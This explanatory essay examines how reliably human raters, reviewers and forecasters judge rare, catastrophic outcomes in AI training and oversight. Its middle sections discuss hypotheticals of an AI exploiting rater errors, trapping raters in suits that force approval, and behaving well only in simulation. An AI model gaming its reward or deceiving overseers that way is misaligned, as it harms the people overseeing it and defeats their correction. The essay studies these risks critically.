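# Is Human Judgment Least Reliable Where the Stakes of AI Are Highest?

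## What the question means and how judgment enters AI training and oversight

Human judgment shapes AI systems before and after release, and it contains errors at both stages. During training, people compare a model's answers, and developers use the comparisons to make the model more likely to give the kind of answer people prefer. Once the system is in use, people approve or refuse its actions and decide which test results count as dangerous.

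The question is whether people's errors of judgment grow as outcomes become rarer, larger or more intense. If they do, human judgment is least reliable where mistakes do the most harm, and this weakness carries over to an AI system that learns from people or is overseen by them. Psychologists and forecasters have studied parts of this question for decades, mostly without AI in mind.

### How human judgment reaches an AI system

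Much of the human judgment in AI training comes from preference comparisons. A rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, usually by loose criteria such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Developers collect many thousands of these choices and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them, using a standard formula called the Bradley-Terry model to turn choices into scores. The reward model then scores far more outputs than people could read, and developers train the main model to score well. A rater's mistake can therefore affect responses that no person reads.

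In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) checked Anthropic-HH, a widely used set of such comparisons, against eight reward models trained by other groups. For about 26% of the comparisons, at most three of the eight models agreed with the human label. The share was 39% for comparisons about harmlessness and 21% for those about helpfulness. This gap is only weak evidence that harm is harder to judge. The reward models can be wrong, and many of the harmlessness pairs held two bad responses, which raters could not report because they had to pick one.

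People also judge the actions of agents, AI systems that use tools to run code, edit files or send messages. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes two arrangements at the company. The user either approves actions one at a time or reviews a whole plan at the start and can still step in later. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the company's coding agent should run low-risk everyday actions without friction and stop for review before higher-risk ones.

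Software does a growing part of that review. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an automated check would replace most approval prompts in the company's coding agent on several subscription plans. Users had been approving 97% of the prompts. Most prompts probably concerned harmless commands, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness, though the same users rejected 39% of the plans they saw. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If this division of labour spreads, a larger share of the decisions left to people will be high-stakes.

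Human judgment also enters through safety evaluations, in which developers test how a model behaves and someone has to decide what counts as a failure and how serious it is. Even when a model does the grading, people usually write the scale. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave examples of questions that have a true answer developers usually cannot obtain, such as whether an agent harmed someone during a long series of actions. Developers can check code by running it, but they would not want to check whether an action is harmful by letting the harm happen.

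### What "high stakes" runs together

"High stakes" loosely covers outcomes that are rare, large, intense or irreversible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished several of these properties in *Existential Risks* (2002), which describes a risk by its scope (how many people it threatens), its intensity (how badly it would affect each of them) and its probability. He also separated endurable harms from terminal ones, from which the victims never recover. A world war fought with conventional weapons would be vast and terrible, but humanity as a whole could recover from it.

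Small actions can be irreversible too. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled nearly a million actions by AI agents and found that 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein treated irreversibility and catastrophe as separate problems. He proposed that regulators facing a possible irreversible harm pay to keep open the option of preventing it later, and that they guard against the worst case where catastrophe is possible. The word "irreversible" also has more than one meaning. Sunstein observed in *Irreversibility* (2010) that any loss is irreversible in the sense that time does not run backwards, so the term may refer more specifically to lost flexibility or to the loss of something unique.

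A useful definition of *stakes* covers both how much harm a wrong judgment would do and whether anyone could undo it. Rarity is separate from stakes, but it matters because judges get little practice with rare events. Bostrom argued, without offering measurements, that nobody can learn about existential disasters by trial and error and that our collective fear of them is probably out of proportion to the threat.

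Scales used in practice tend to mix these properties. To compare automated with manual approval, Anthropic graded agent sessions for harm from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file, which is fully reversible, scores 0. Deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and company-wide, irreversible harm, such as leaking all of a firm's source code, scores 10. Because size and permanence rise together on this scale, it is unclear where a huge but reversible outage belongs. The scale also stops at 10, so a disaster a hundred times worse than the leak would get the same score.

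### Four tasks and three ways to fail

AI developers ask people for at least four different things:

- **Estimating a chance.** How likely is it that criminals will use this model to attack a power grid? The answer is a probability. Over many questions one can check its calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen.
- **Noticing a danger.** One command among several hundred would erase the backups. The reviewer catches it or does not, and people miss a target more often when it is rare (the prevalence effect).
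- **Rating severity.** How bad would it be, on some scale? Often there is no agreed true value to compare with.
- **Choosing between two outputs.** The answer gives an order and no distance. A rater who prefers a polite refusal to bomb-making instructions and a rater who prefers the slightly clearer of two summaries each record a single choice.

A person may do well at one of these and badly at another, so evidence about disaster forecasts does not necessarily apply to preference comparisons.

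Judgments can also fall short in accuracy or in agreement. *Accuracy* is closeness to the truth, where the truth can be known. *Agreement* is how closely the answers of different judges, or of one judge on two occasions, match. Treating agreement as a sign of accuracy can mislead, as Yeh and colleagues' data show. They had three annotators relabel a sample of the comparisons, with the added option of calling both responses bad. The annotators agreed more on the harmlessness pairs than on the helpfulness pairs, but their majority verdicts on the harmlessness pairs matched the committee of models less well. Much of their agreement was probably in calling both responses bad, which the committee could not do.

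*Sensitivity to scale* is whether a judgment changes in proportion when the harm or its probability changes. A panel could rank every disaster in the right order, with perfect agreement, and still value preventing a million deaths barely more than preventing a thousand. Psychologists call this scope insensitivity. It matters little when people only have to pick the worse of two outcomes, but it matters a great deal when they have to weigh a small chance of the larger disaster against a high chance of the smaller one.

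### Low-stakes and high-stakes settings

How much an error matters depends partly on whether anyone has the chance to correct it. *Low stakes alignment* (2021), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, calls a setting low-stakes when no handful of decisions matters much by itself. Only average behaviour over long periods matters, where "long" means much longer than developers need to gather new data and retrain. When circumstances change, the system may behave badly for a while, but developers then train it on the new cases, and its behaviour improves before anything irreversible happens.

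Christiano also gives a formal version. Let ρ be the largest loss any single decision can cause, k the number of decisions the system makes before training catches up, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, relative to a perfectly aligned system, within a limit proportional to ρk√T. Because of the square root, a hundred times as many decisions raise the limit only tenfold, and the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero. The guarantee is useful only if ρk, the damage possible before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

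This argument assumes a perfect training objective, which human raters do not supply. Their random errors largely cancel out over many ratings, but retraining reinforces mistakes that most of them share. Christiano himself warns that a world of small, slow steps can still "deteriorate in a thousand tiny pieces" that humans fail to understand, so decisions that are each low-stakes can be high-stakes together.

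Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we would not let it happen "even a single time". His example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. In his model, a judge, perhaps a quality analyst, labels records of the agent's behaviour, some of which may be invented, as catastrophic or not during training. Once the agent is at work, there is no time to ask the judge, and the first catastrophe counts as complete failure. The judge therefore has to identify catastrophes in advance, largely from imagined cases, and nothing later makes up for a kind the judge did not recognise. Christiano thinks a human judge is adequate only for weak systems, because a powerful system might take catastrophic actions that look inoffensive.

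The distinction is still in use. In the AXRP interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler, a machine-learning researcher, credits Christiano with splitting alignment into two main parts, which are telling good actions from bad ones, which people find hard, and avoiding catastrophe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines an argument that an AI research agent would be safe because training keeps its share of mistakes below some small limit and its setting tolerates that many. To make the setting tolerant, the agent works in an offline data centre that its operators regularly reset, on questions that exclude value judgments. The argument also depends on the assumption that human input rewards correct answers reliably enough.

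Outside such a setting, a low error rate is less reassuring. In Anthropic's sample of agent actions, 0.8%, or about 8,000, were irreversible. A reviewer who erred once in a thousand would misjudge eight of them. Eight errors would be acceptable if they all involved emails to customers, but not if one let an agent destroy a hospital's records.

### Why extreme ratings err most even without bias

Even if raters were unbiased and no noisier about grave cases than about mild ones, their most extreme ratings would still contain the largest errors.

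Suppose the true severity of incidents in a large collection follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, so an average incident has severity 0. Each incident's rating is its true severity plus independent random noise that follows the same bell curve. If one incident is rated 3, how severe should we expect it to be?

The two variances add up to 2, so true severity accounts for half of the variation in ratings, and the best guess keeps half of the rating:

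expected true severity = 1 / (1 + 1) × 3 = 1.5

The other 1.5 is noise. A rating of 3 can come from a very severe incident with little noise or from a moderate one with a lot of upward noise, and moderate incidents are much more common. The typical error (the root mean square) is about 0.7 at a rating of 0 and about 1.7 at a rating of 3.

Statisticians call this regression to the mean. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) describes an everyday case in which a student who did unusually well on one exam, partly through luck, will on average score closer to their real ability on the next. The study also describes a ceiling effect, in which scores cluster near 100 and no longer distinguish one student from another. A severity scale that ends at 10 has the same limit, so raters who give 10 to both a disaster and a much larger one may do so only because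 the scale has no higher score.

The factor of one half in the worked example is also the expected correlation between two raters, which *SCRIBE* (2026), a study of how to represent meaning, defines as the reliability of a single rater. Real raters can be noisier. *SCRIBE* reports reliabilities between about 0.25 and 0.40 across three sets of ratings. Averaging over several raters reduces the noise. With four independent raters in the worked example, a mean rating of 3 implies an expected severity of 2.4.

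The exact figures depend on the assumption that true severity and the raters' errors both follow bell curves. A very high rating is more credible if extreme disasters are more common than a bell curve predicts, and less credible if extreme rating errors are.

A fair test of human judgment has to allow for all this, and for the reverse error, where a sound judge looks biased. A judge who understands regression to the mean might report 1.5 whenever the first impression is 3. Whatever number this judge reports, the incidents given that number have that true severity on average. Yet among incidents whose true severity is 3, the judge's reports average 1.5, so a critic who looks only at the disasters will conclude that the judge understates them by half.

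*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated the effect with 10,000 simulated outcomes. It compared an ideal forecaster, who makes the best use of the available information, with an "extremist" who adds 2.5 to every ideal forecast. Over all outcomes, the ideal forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. Over only the highest 5% of outcomes, the ideal forecaster's error was 1.35 and the extremist's was 1.16, so the worse forecaster scored better. People judged only after disasters therefore have a reason to exaggerate, as *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out. The remedy is to group cases by forecast and compare the forecasts in each group with the group's average outcome.

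Anyone who audits AI oversight can make the same mistake. Auditing only the approved actions that ended in damage will make the reviewers look too lenient, however good they are, and auditing only the incidents that raters scored highest will make the raters look alarmist. To show that judgment gets worse at the extremes, researchers have to choose cases without regard to their outcomes or the raters' scores, and then find larger errors than constant noise would produce.

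## The main views and the points on which they part

People who distrust human judgment about catastrophes give different reasons, which imply that different judgments will go wrong. Some think people reason worse as the stakes rise. Others reply that the gravest cases are the easiest to judge, since anyone can tell a massacre from a minor offense. Two psychologists have proposed that reliability depends only on the judge's chance to learn, regardless of the stakes. People also disagree about the remedy. Some would improve the judgments, while others would rely on them less when someone has to act.

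### Judgment worsens as the stakes rise

In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006, published in 2008 in a book Bostrom co-edited), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky drew on decades of psychology experiments to argue that people are badly equipped to think about disasters that could end humanity. One reason is that people judge how likely an event is partly by how easily examples come to mind, and human extinction has never happened, so there are no examples to recall. Research on flood plains also suggested that residents treat the worst recent flood as the upper limit of what they need to worry about, so experience of small hazards can make people more confident about large ones.

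People's feelings also don't grow in proportion to the numbers at stake. In one survey, researchers asked three groups how much extra tax they would pay to keep birds from drowning in oil ponds. They told the first group that 2,000 birds were at risk, the second 20,000 and the third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. When other researchers raised the stated risk of death from chlorinated drinking water 600-fold, the amount people said they would pay to reduce it rose only fourfold.

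People are also overconfident when they give extreme odds. In another experiment, subjects picked the more common of two causes of death and gave odds that they were right. They were well calibrated up to odds of 3:1. When they gave odds of 100:1, they were right 73% of the time. At a million to one or more, they were right 90% of the time, which justifies odds of only 9:1.

Yudkowsky doubted that people think better when more depends on it. Subjects in these experiments do not err on purpose, he argued, so they do not learn how to do better from being offered a larger reward. As evidence, he cited an experiment in China that offered the equivalent of three months' salary. He suspected that telling people humanity's survival is at stake might even make their thinking worse, by increasing their wish for a quick and definite answer.

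Most of this evidence supports only the weaker claim that people make similar mistakes at every level of stakes, not that their thinking gets worse as the stakes rise. Nobody in the odds experiment had anything serious to lose. Still, the same habit can produce a larger error when more is at stake. Someone who would pay $80 whether 2,000 or 200,000 birds are in danger is much further off in the second case. The chapter also describes a study of perceived risks in which people overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones, so people don't simply neglect rare events.

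Only one of Yudkowsky's claims is about how thinking changes with the size of the harm. The worst disasters in recorded history killed on the order of 100 million people. He suggested that when people consider death tolls well beyond that, they switch to a "separate magisterium" in which they discuss extinction calmly, as if it belonged to myth or fiction. He called this an anecdotal observation and noted that nobody had yet done experiments on the psychology of existential risk.

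He later extended the case to AI training in *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His premise is that human raters make regular, predictable errors, so he reasons that the model that best predicts their ratings must also predict their errors. An AI that optimises hard for those ratings will then favour the outputs that people overrate, and he concludes that a perfect version of this process kills the raters. He also warns that operators used to harmless systems will themselves face unfamiliar conditions once a system becomes dangerous.

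In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (Tyre and Wentworth, 2023), Eli Tyre asked why a reward model that is a little off should be catastrophic. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied that a little off is fine if the model is roughly right everywhere, but that human ratings are wildly wrong in some regions. He made an exception for cases where the true value and the model's score are both very low, in which the model can sometimes be further off, depending on the environment and on how capable the AI is.

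This exception fails once an AI has to weigh risks, because raters then need to know how bad a catastrophe is, not just that it is bad. Suppose a blackout deserves a score of −10 and human extinction −1,000,000, but raters, and the reward model trained on their scores, give extinction −20. The AI still correctly prefers a certain blackout to certain extinction. But if it has to choose between a certain blackout and a 10% chance of extinction, it compares −10 with −2 and takes the gamble, whose true expected value is −100,000.

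### Extreme cases are the clear ones

The opposite view begins with how people compare things. In the Bradley-Terry formula behind reward models, the chance that a rater picks the better of two outputs depends on the gap *d* between their true scores:

chance of picking the better one = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−d</sup>)

A gap of 0.5 gives 62%, not much better than chance, and a gap of 4 gives 98%. If raters' noise stays constant, they should be most reliable when one output is disastrous and the other is ordinary.

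A shared sense of grave wrongs would also help. Wentworth imagined an AI that locks its raters into suits that force them to press the thumbs-up button. Tyre replied that training would penalise such plans heavily. An AI might learn that violating people's bodily autonomy is very bad from labels that say so of stabbing, shooting and freezing people. None of these labels requires subtle judgment. Yeh and colleagues found that annotators agreed more about harmlessness than about helpfulness, which is weak evidence that people share such a sense.

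The argument is strongest when people are given harms that have already been described and measured. Those who must estimate the sizes themselves can miss very large differences. In the study of perceived risks that Yudkowsky cites, subjects thought accidents caused as many deaths as disease, although disease caused about sixteen times as many.

People may also find it hard to compare two catastrophes, even if they can easily compare a catastrophe with a minor mishap. Yudkowsky reports evidence that people perceive numbers of deaths on a roughly logarithmic scale, so that equal proportional increases feel equally large. An increase from 10 million deaths to 11 million would then feel no larger than one from 100 to 110, although it adds a million deaths.

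A widely shared conviction can be mistaken. A commenter on Tyre and Wentworth's dialogue asks for the highest cost worth paying to save one child from leukaemia. The commenter thinks that most people would call the cost infinite, and that an AI that learned this answer would be lethal. The commenter offers no survey, but the example shows how judges could agree strongly about a grave matter because only one answer is socially acceptable.

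Wentworth did not dispute that raters would condemn the thumbs-up suits, but worried about what the AI would learn from their verdict. It might learn not to harm people, or it might learn that the people who produce the real ratings will mark down a plan to trap simulated raters. In the second case, it would behave well in simulation and trap the real raters when it could, because doing so would get it excellent ratings. Tyre tentatively came to accept this reasoning but doubted any confident argument about what superintelligent systems will be like.

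### The judge's chance to learn

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein spent much of his studying experts whose intuitions work. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they report that they worked together for several years to find out where they disagreed, and found few disagreements. They concluded that intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must have stable links between the cues a person can pick up and what happens next, and the person must have had long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

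High stakes do not rule out either condition, and they do not ruin judgment on their own. Fire commanders in Klein's studies usually thought of a single plan, ran through it mentally and acted. Over more than a decade, they had learned to notice signs that a house was about to collapse. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first they could not explain how, but interviews later revealed cues missing from the medical literature, a few of them the opposite of the signs in adults.

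The same professionals can fail in situations they have had little practice with. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters facing a skyscraper fire where the heat shielding has been unexpectedly damaged, and weather forecasters, who predict everyday temperature and rain better than hail. Rare events can also offer weaker cues. In their account, the few loans that will default are hard to pick out because defaults are uncommon, and lenders have largely handed the task to algorithms.

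The article's argument extends easily to human extinction and AI, though it discusses neither. Nobody has practised preventing extinction, and an error brings no usable feedback. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the case of an early twentieth-century physician who tested his hunches about which patients would develop typhoid by feeling their tongues. He did not wash his hands, so he infected the patients, which seemed to confirm his hunches. A reviewer who approves hundreds of an AI agent's actions and never hears of any harm is misled in a similar but milder way, because silence follows both the safe approvals and the dangerous ones whose damage has yet to appear.

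According to Kahneman and Klein, people also cannot tell from how an intuition feels whether it comes from skill or from a crude shortcut. An oversight scheme that asks reviewers to escalate whenever they feel unsure therefore misses the cases where they feel sure but lack skill.

One weakness of this account is that regularity is hard to assess in advance. When the psychologist Philip Tetlock began studying experts' long-range political forecasts, it was not obvious how accurate they would be, and it took fifteen years to become clear that the experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Calling an environment irregular only after experts have failed in it does not explain their failure. Another weakness is that regularity and feedback matter for predictions, but many judgments about catastrophe are about how bad an outcome would be. A rater could not learn from any amount of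 feedback how much worse a million deaths are than a thousand.

### Repairing the judgment

If people judge badly because they lack feedback, one answer is to create it. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, acknowledge two obstacles, which they treat as design problems. The first is that ordinary forecasting tournaments, which score people against events, suit extreme risks badly because the events may be decades away. The second is that people overweight tiny probabilities when a question draws attention to them and ignore them otherwise.

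Their main proposal is reciprocal scoring. Organisers randomly assign forecasters with excellent records to separate teams, and each team tries to predict the other's median judgment. Forecasters then get feedback on a 25-year forecast within days. If the teams cannot collude, and each expects the other to work hard at finding the truth, the best way to predict the other team is to do the same. They also propose diagrams that break an unlikely event into a chain of likelier steps, and practice judging probabilities below 1% in simulated worlds.

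The choice of scoring rule affects how heavily forecasters are penalised for underestimating rare events. If *f* is the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened, the usual Brier score is 2(1 − f)², where 2 is the worst result, and the logarithmic score is ln f, which has no lower limit. Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a probability of 1 in 1,000, another gives it 1 in a million, and the disaster happens. Their Brier scores are 1.996 and 2.000, while their logarithmic scores are −6.9 and −13.8. Only the logarithmic rule gives forecasters much reason to distinguish between the two probabilities.

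Karger and colleagues illustrate the possible gain from their methods with a threat that has a 10% chance of wiping out humanity by 2100. A policy chosen by a trusted expert reduces that chance to 8%, and the full set of methods reduces it to 5.7%. They say these figures are guesswork. A more serious difficulty is that reciprocal scoring measures agreement, so two teams with the same blind spot would both score well. They treat such scores as a second-best "silver standard" whose reliability has to be shown, for example by predicting objective indicators. They also note that the scores correlate highly with ordinary accuracy scores, at least in the short run, but short-run questions would not reveal blind spots about extinction.

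In AI training, the usual remedy is to pair people with machines. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) plans for teams in which each side covers the other's weaknesses, and warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer may defer to the AI. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested how well such pairings could judge the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Individual people were right 75.1% of the time, majority votes 80.6%, and an AI with a search engine 87.7%. The researchers then kept the AI's rating where its confidence was high and used the human majority for the 280 sentences where it was low. Accuracy rose to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when the people could see the AI's search results and selected quotations.

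Showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdict made them more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Showing them only the evidence helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. In a later round with more practised raters, the evidence no longer helped, and the fullest assistance made them less accurate.

### Whether people are the standard for human values

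Values, unlike facts, may have no outside standard to be judged against. Jain and colleagues argue that people are "definitionally more accurate" than any AI about human preferences. They add that values keep evolving, so an AI is unlikely to work out what people want in a completely new situation without consulting them. If that is right, some judgments about catastrophe that look mistaken may not be.

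On a modest reading of the claim, nothing counts as a human value unless humans hold it, so evidence about human values has to come from humans somehow. That seems hard to deny. On a bolder reading, a person's answer to a particular question is correct because a person gave it, which does not follow. In an experiment Yudkowsky describes, one group rated its support for an airport safety measure "saving 150 lives" on a scale from 0 to 20, and another group used the same scale to rate a measure "saving 98% of 150 lives". The average ratings were 10.4 and 13.6. If people's answers set the standard, the second measure is better even though it saves fewer lives.

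A deeper objection is that such inconsistency may mean there is no correct answer for raters to find. Even under better conditions, such as more time and deliberation, their answers would still depend on the order of the arguments and on what they had read beforehand. On this view, developers should stop trying to perfect the raters and aim for an AI that learns values in a way that tolerates contradiction.

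A stronger claim is that a sufficiently good AI could predict what a human committee would decide, so the committee would not need to meet and nobody could manipulate it. But checking the prediction would still require human judgment, and an AI that could predict people that well might also be able to deceive them. These objections don't refute the modest reading, but it offers little reassurance about extreme cases. People who judge extinction or unprecedented suffering are responding to a description of something they have never experienced, so the wording can influence their answers more.

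### Relying on judgment less when it is time to act

The alternative to repair is to make as many decisions as possible in advance. The best support for this view comes from comparisons between experts and simple formulas. Kahneman and Klein report a review of 136 such studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, in which the formulas did better in 63, the experts in 8, and neither in 65. In an older experiment, 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality tests, and the researcher built a statistical model of how each clinician weighed the scores. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians. The models had no information that the clinicians lacked, but they weighed the scores consistently. By the same logic, a rule that a person writes down in advance might produce better decisions than that person's judgment at the time.

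Judgment can also fail at the moment of action. In one study Yudkowsky cites, people under time pressure were more likely to judge both the risks and the benefits of a technology by their general good or bad feeling about it. Adding reviewers can backfire too. When smoke seeped into a room, 75% of subjects who were alone reported it, but only 38% of groups of three did. The case for handing most decisions to fixed checks already looks strong in routine oversight, where users of Anthropic's coding agent approved nearly all of its requests.

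The case for using a formula is weaker for unprecedented disasters. Kahneman and Klein point out that a good formula needs a reliable measure of success, a body of similar cases and conditions that will not soon change. An extinction risk from AI offers none of these. People must also supervise the formula, and they become passive and less vigilant when a machine is in charge. Those who write the rules have more time than a reviewer in an emergency, but they still have to imagine events that nobody has seen.

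Some would skip the estimates and make institutions robust against extreme events of any kind, as the writer Nassim Taleb recommends. Karger and colleagues recall that Tetlock tried to write a paper with Taleb, but the collaboration broke down partly over this. Tetlock objected that protecting against every extreme risk is very expensive, so someone has to set priorities, which requires probabilities.

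### What each view leads one to expect

The table shows what to expect if each explanation is right. Most entries are inferences from the arguments, since few of the writers made predictions this specific.

| | Judgment worsens with the stakes | Extremes are the clear cases | The chance to learn decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rarity** | Errors grow, because people recall no examples | Rarity matters little if people recognise the event when they see it | Errors grow, unless training supplies practice and quick feedback |
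| **Size** | Judgments rise much less than the harm does | People order outcomes better as the gap widens | Size has no effect of its own |
| **Intensity** | One vivid victim crowds out number and duration | People recognise extreme suffering without having felt it | People judge well only what they have often experienced |
| **Agreement** | Agreement proves little, because people share biases | Judges agree most about the gravest cases | Judges agree where they learned from the same feedback |
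| **Attention** | Knowing that disaster is possible does not sharpen the eye | A dangerous action stands out | Reviewers miss what they rarely meet, harmful or not |
| **Transmission into reward models** | The model learns the errors and optimisation seeks them out | Correct labels for grave harms carry over to new cases | Ratings mislead most where raters never see the consequences |

The views in the outer columns both predict that people will judge catastrophes poorly, so finding that they do doesn't help us choose between them. Better tests are high-stakes work with plenty of practice, such as the nurses', and trivial tasks with hardly any. If people do well at the first and badly at the second, high stakes are not what makes their judgment unreliable. But if their judgment gets worse as the potential harm grows while practice stays the same, the higher stakes are the cause.

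The first two columns conflict less than they seem to, since a rater can rank disasters correctly and still be insensitive to their scale.

The dispute about transmission is partly mathematical. A commenter on Tyre and Wentworth's dialogue treats each rating as true value plus error and imagines an AI that selects more and more strongly for high ratings. If extremely good outputs are easier to find than extremely large errors, the selected outputs really are good. Another commenter objects that real errors depend on the true value, which invalidates the simple version of the argument.

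The remaining disagreement is over whether the remedies help in extreme cases or only on average. Those who favour repairing human judgment expect the gains to extend to extreme cases, while those who would rely on it less suspect that the gains come from ordinary ones. Both sides could cite Jain and colleagues' result. The AI alone made about 236 errors in the 1,918 sentences. By subtraction, about 125 of them were in sentences where its confidence was high, so no person would have checked them under the combined scheme. Average accuracy still improved. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm those 125 errors could do, which average accuracy does not measure because it counts every error equally.

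## Estimating the chance of rare disasters

Weighing errors by the harm they could do requires an estimate of how likely that harm is, and for a rare disaster the estimate usually comes from a person. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people misjudge how likely rare events are. Whether people overestimate or underestimate the chance of a rare event depends a good deal on how they learned about it.

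### Described risks and experienced risks

Yudkowsky cites a study of perceived risks, *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), by Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues. They asked people how many Americans die each year from each of 41 causes. People overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. They also gave higher estimates for dramatic causes than for undramatic ones that kill about as many people. The researchers told each subject the true figure for one cause as a starting point. Subjects told that 50,000 people a year died in motor accidents generally gave higher estimates than those told that 1,000 died by electrocution.

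Part of this pattern could arise without bias. A guess about a cause that kills two people a year can be thousands too high but at most two too low, and regression to the mean pulls the remaining guesses towards the middle. The effect of drama is harder to explain this way, because it appears even among causes of similar frequency.

People who learn about a risk from their own experience tend to make the opposite error. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Ralph Hertwig and colleagues offered people a choice between losing 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32. Of those who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who had to discover the odds by drawing samples. The typical person in the second group drew about seven times from each option, and seven draws miss a 10% event 48% of the time, so many of them had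 never seen the loss when they chose.

Both situations occur in AI oversight. Someone who writes a safety policy reads about disasters that have never happened, often in vivid detail, and may give them too much weight. A reviewer who approves an agent's actions all day learns from experience. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the reviewer has an 82% chance of seeing none in the first 200.

### Credit for having called it

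After a disaster, people look for whoever predicted it. Extreme forecasts drew outsized attention after the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic, according to *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026). Lerch and colleagues' simulation showed why having predicted a disaster is a poor sign of a good forecaster. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang found the same thing in real forecasts from a regular *Wall Street Journal* survey of economists. Economists who had correctly predicted more of the extreme outcomes tended to have worse records overall.

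A company that recruits safety reviewers because they predicted the last accident therefore risks hiring people who predict many accidents that never happen. That might still be acceptable, because Denrell and Fang measured average accuracy, and a forecaster with a poor average could be worth listening to if a missed crash does far more harm than a false alarm.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

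The fullest attempt to estimate the probability of human extinction is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute's paper *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 people took part between June and October 2022. Some were specialists in AI, nuclear war, climate change or pandemics. Others were superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate forecasts on short-range questions. Participants made forecasts and then tried to persuade one another.

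The median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For extinction from any cause, the figures were 6% and 1%.

These medians hardly moved. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that participants had incentives to share their best arguments during four months of discussion, yet neither side materially changed the other's views. They find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence methodically, but less so if people look for confirmation when they run little risk of being embarrassed by what happens. In support, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run. These believers also overestimated how much long-run risk other participants saw.

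The first of these observations is weak evidence of bias, because anyone who expects the danger to come from systems far more capable than today's would sincerely forecast a fairly ordinary few years and a dangerous century. The second is stronger evidence, because it is an error about something that can be checked. Neither explains why the sceptics were just as hard to persuade.

The tournament's two medians for AI extinction differ by a factor of about eight, so whatever probability the evidence supported, at least one of them was off by a factor of 2.8 or more, though nobody can say which. A later project brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. By the same reasoning, at least one of those groups was off by a factor of about 13 or more.

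### Five per cent or one in 15 million

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. When they answered in percentages, their median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, and their median for extinction caused by AI was 2%. In a follow-up survey, the researchers showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, then asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The examples included a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10,000,000). The median chance fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

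The first of those answers is 750,000 times lower than the 5% from the earlier survey. The researchers changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The examples may explain much of the drop. An answer of 1 in 15 million is just beyond the rarest example mentioned above, as one would expect if people thought "less likely than becoming president" and picked a number to match. Asking for a percentage may raise answers, because the percentages people see in daily life are mostly between 1 and 99. Lichtenstein and colleagues' starting figures had a similar but much smaller effect on guesses about deaths.

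Most respondents probably had no probability in mind, only a feeling that extinction was possible but unlikely, which they expressed in whatever numbers the question suggested. Experts and superforecasters had thought more about the subject or were more used to small probabilities, so the format probably affected them less. But even if the "1 in X" version lowered the experts' answers by a factor of only 100, their 3% for AI extinction would become about 1 in 3,300. Many people who quote the 3% as a reason for concern would find the second figure much less alarming.

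### What the first results showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. These questions concerned nearer-term and more ordinary matters than extinction, such as AI benchmarks, renewable energy and nuclear weapons. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, reports that superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

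Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. On four questions, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. The worst miss was on the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

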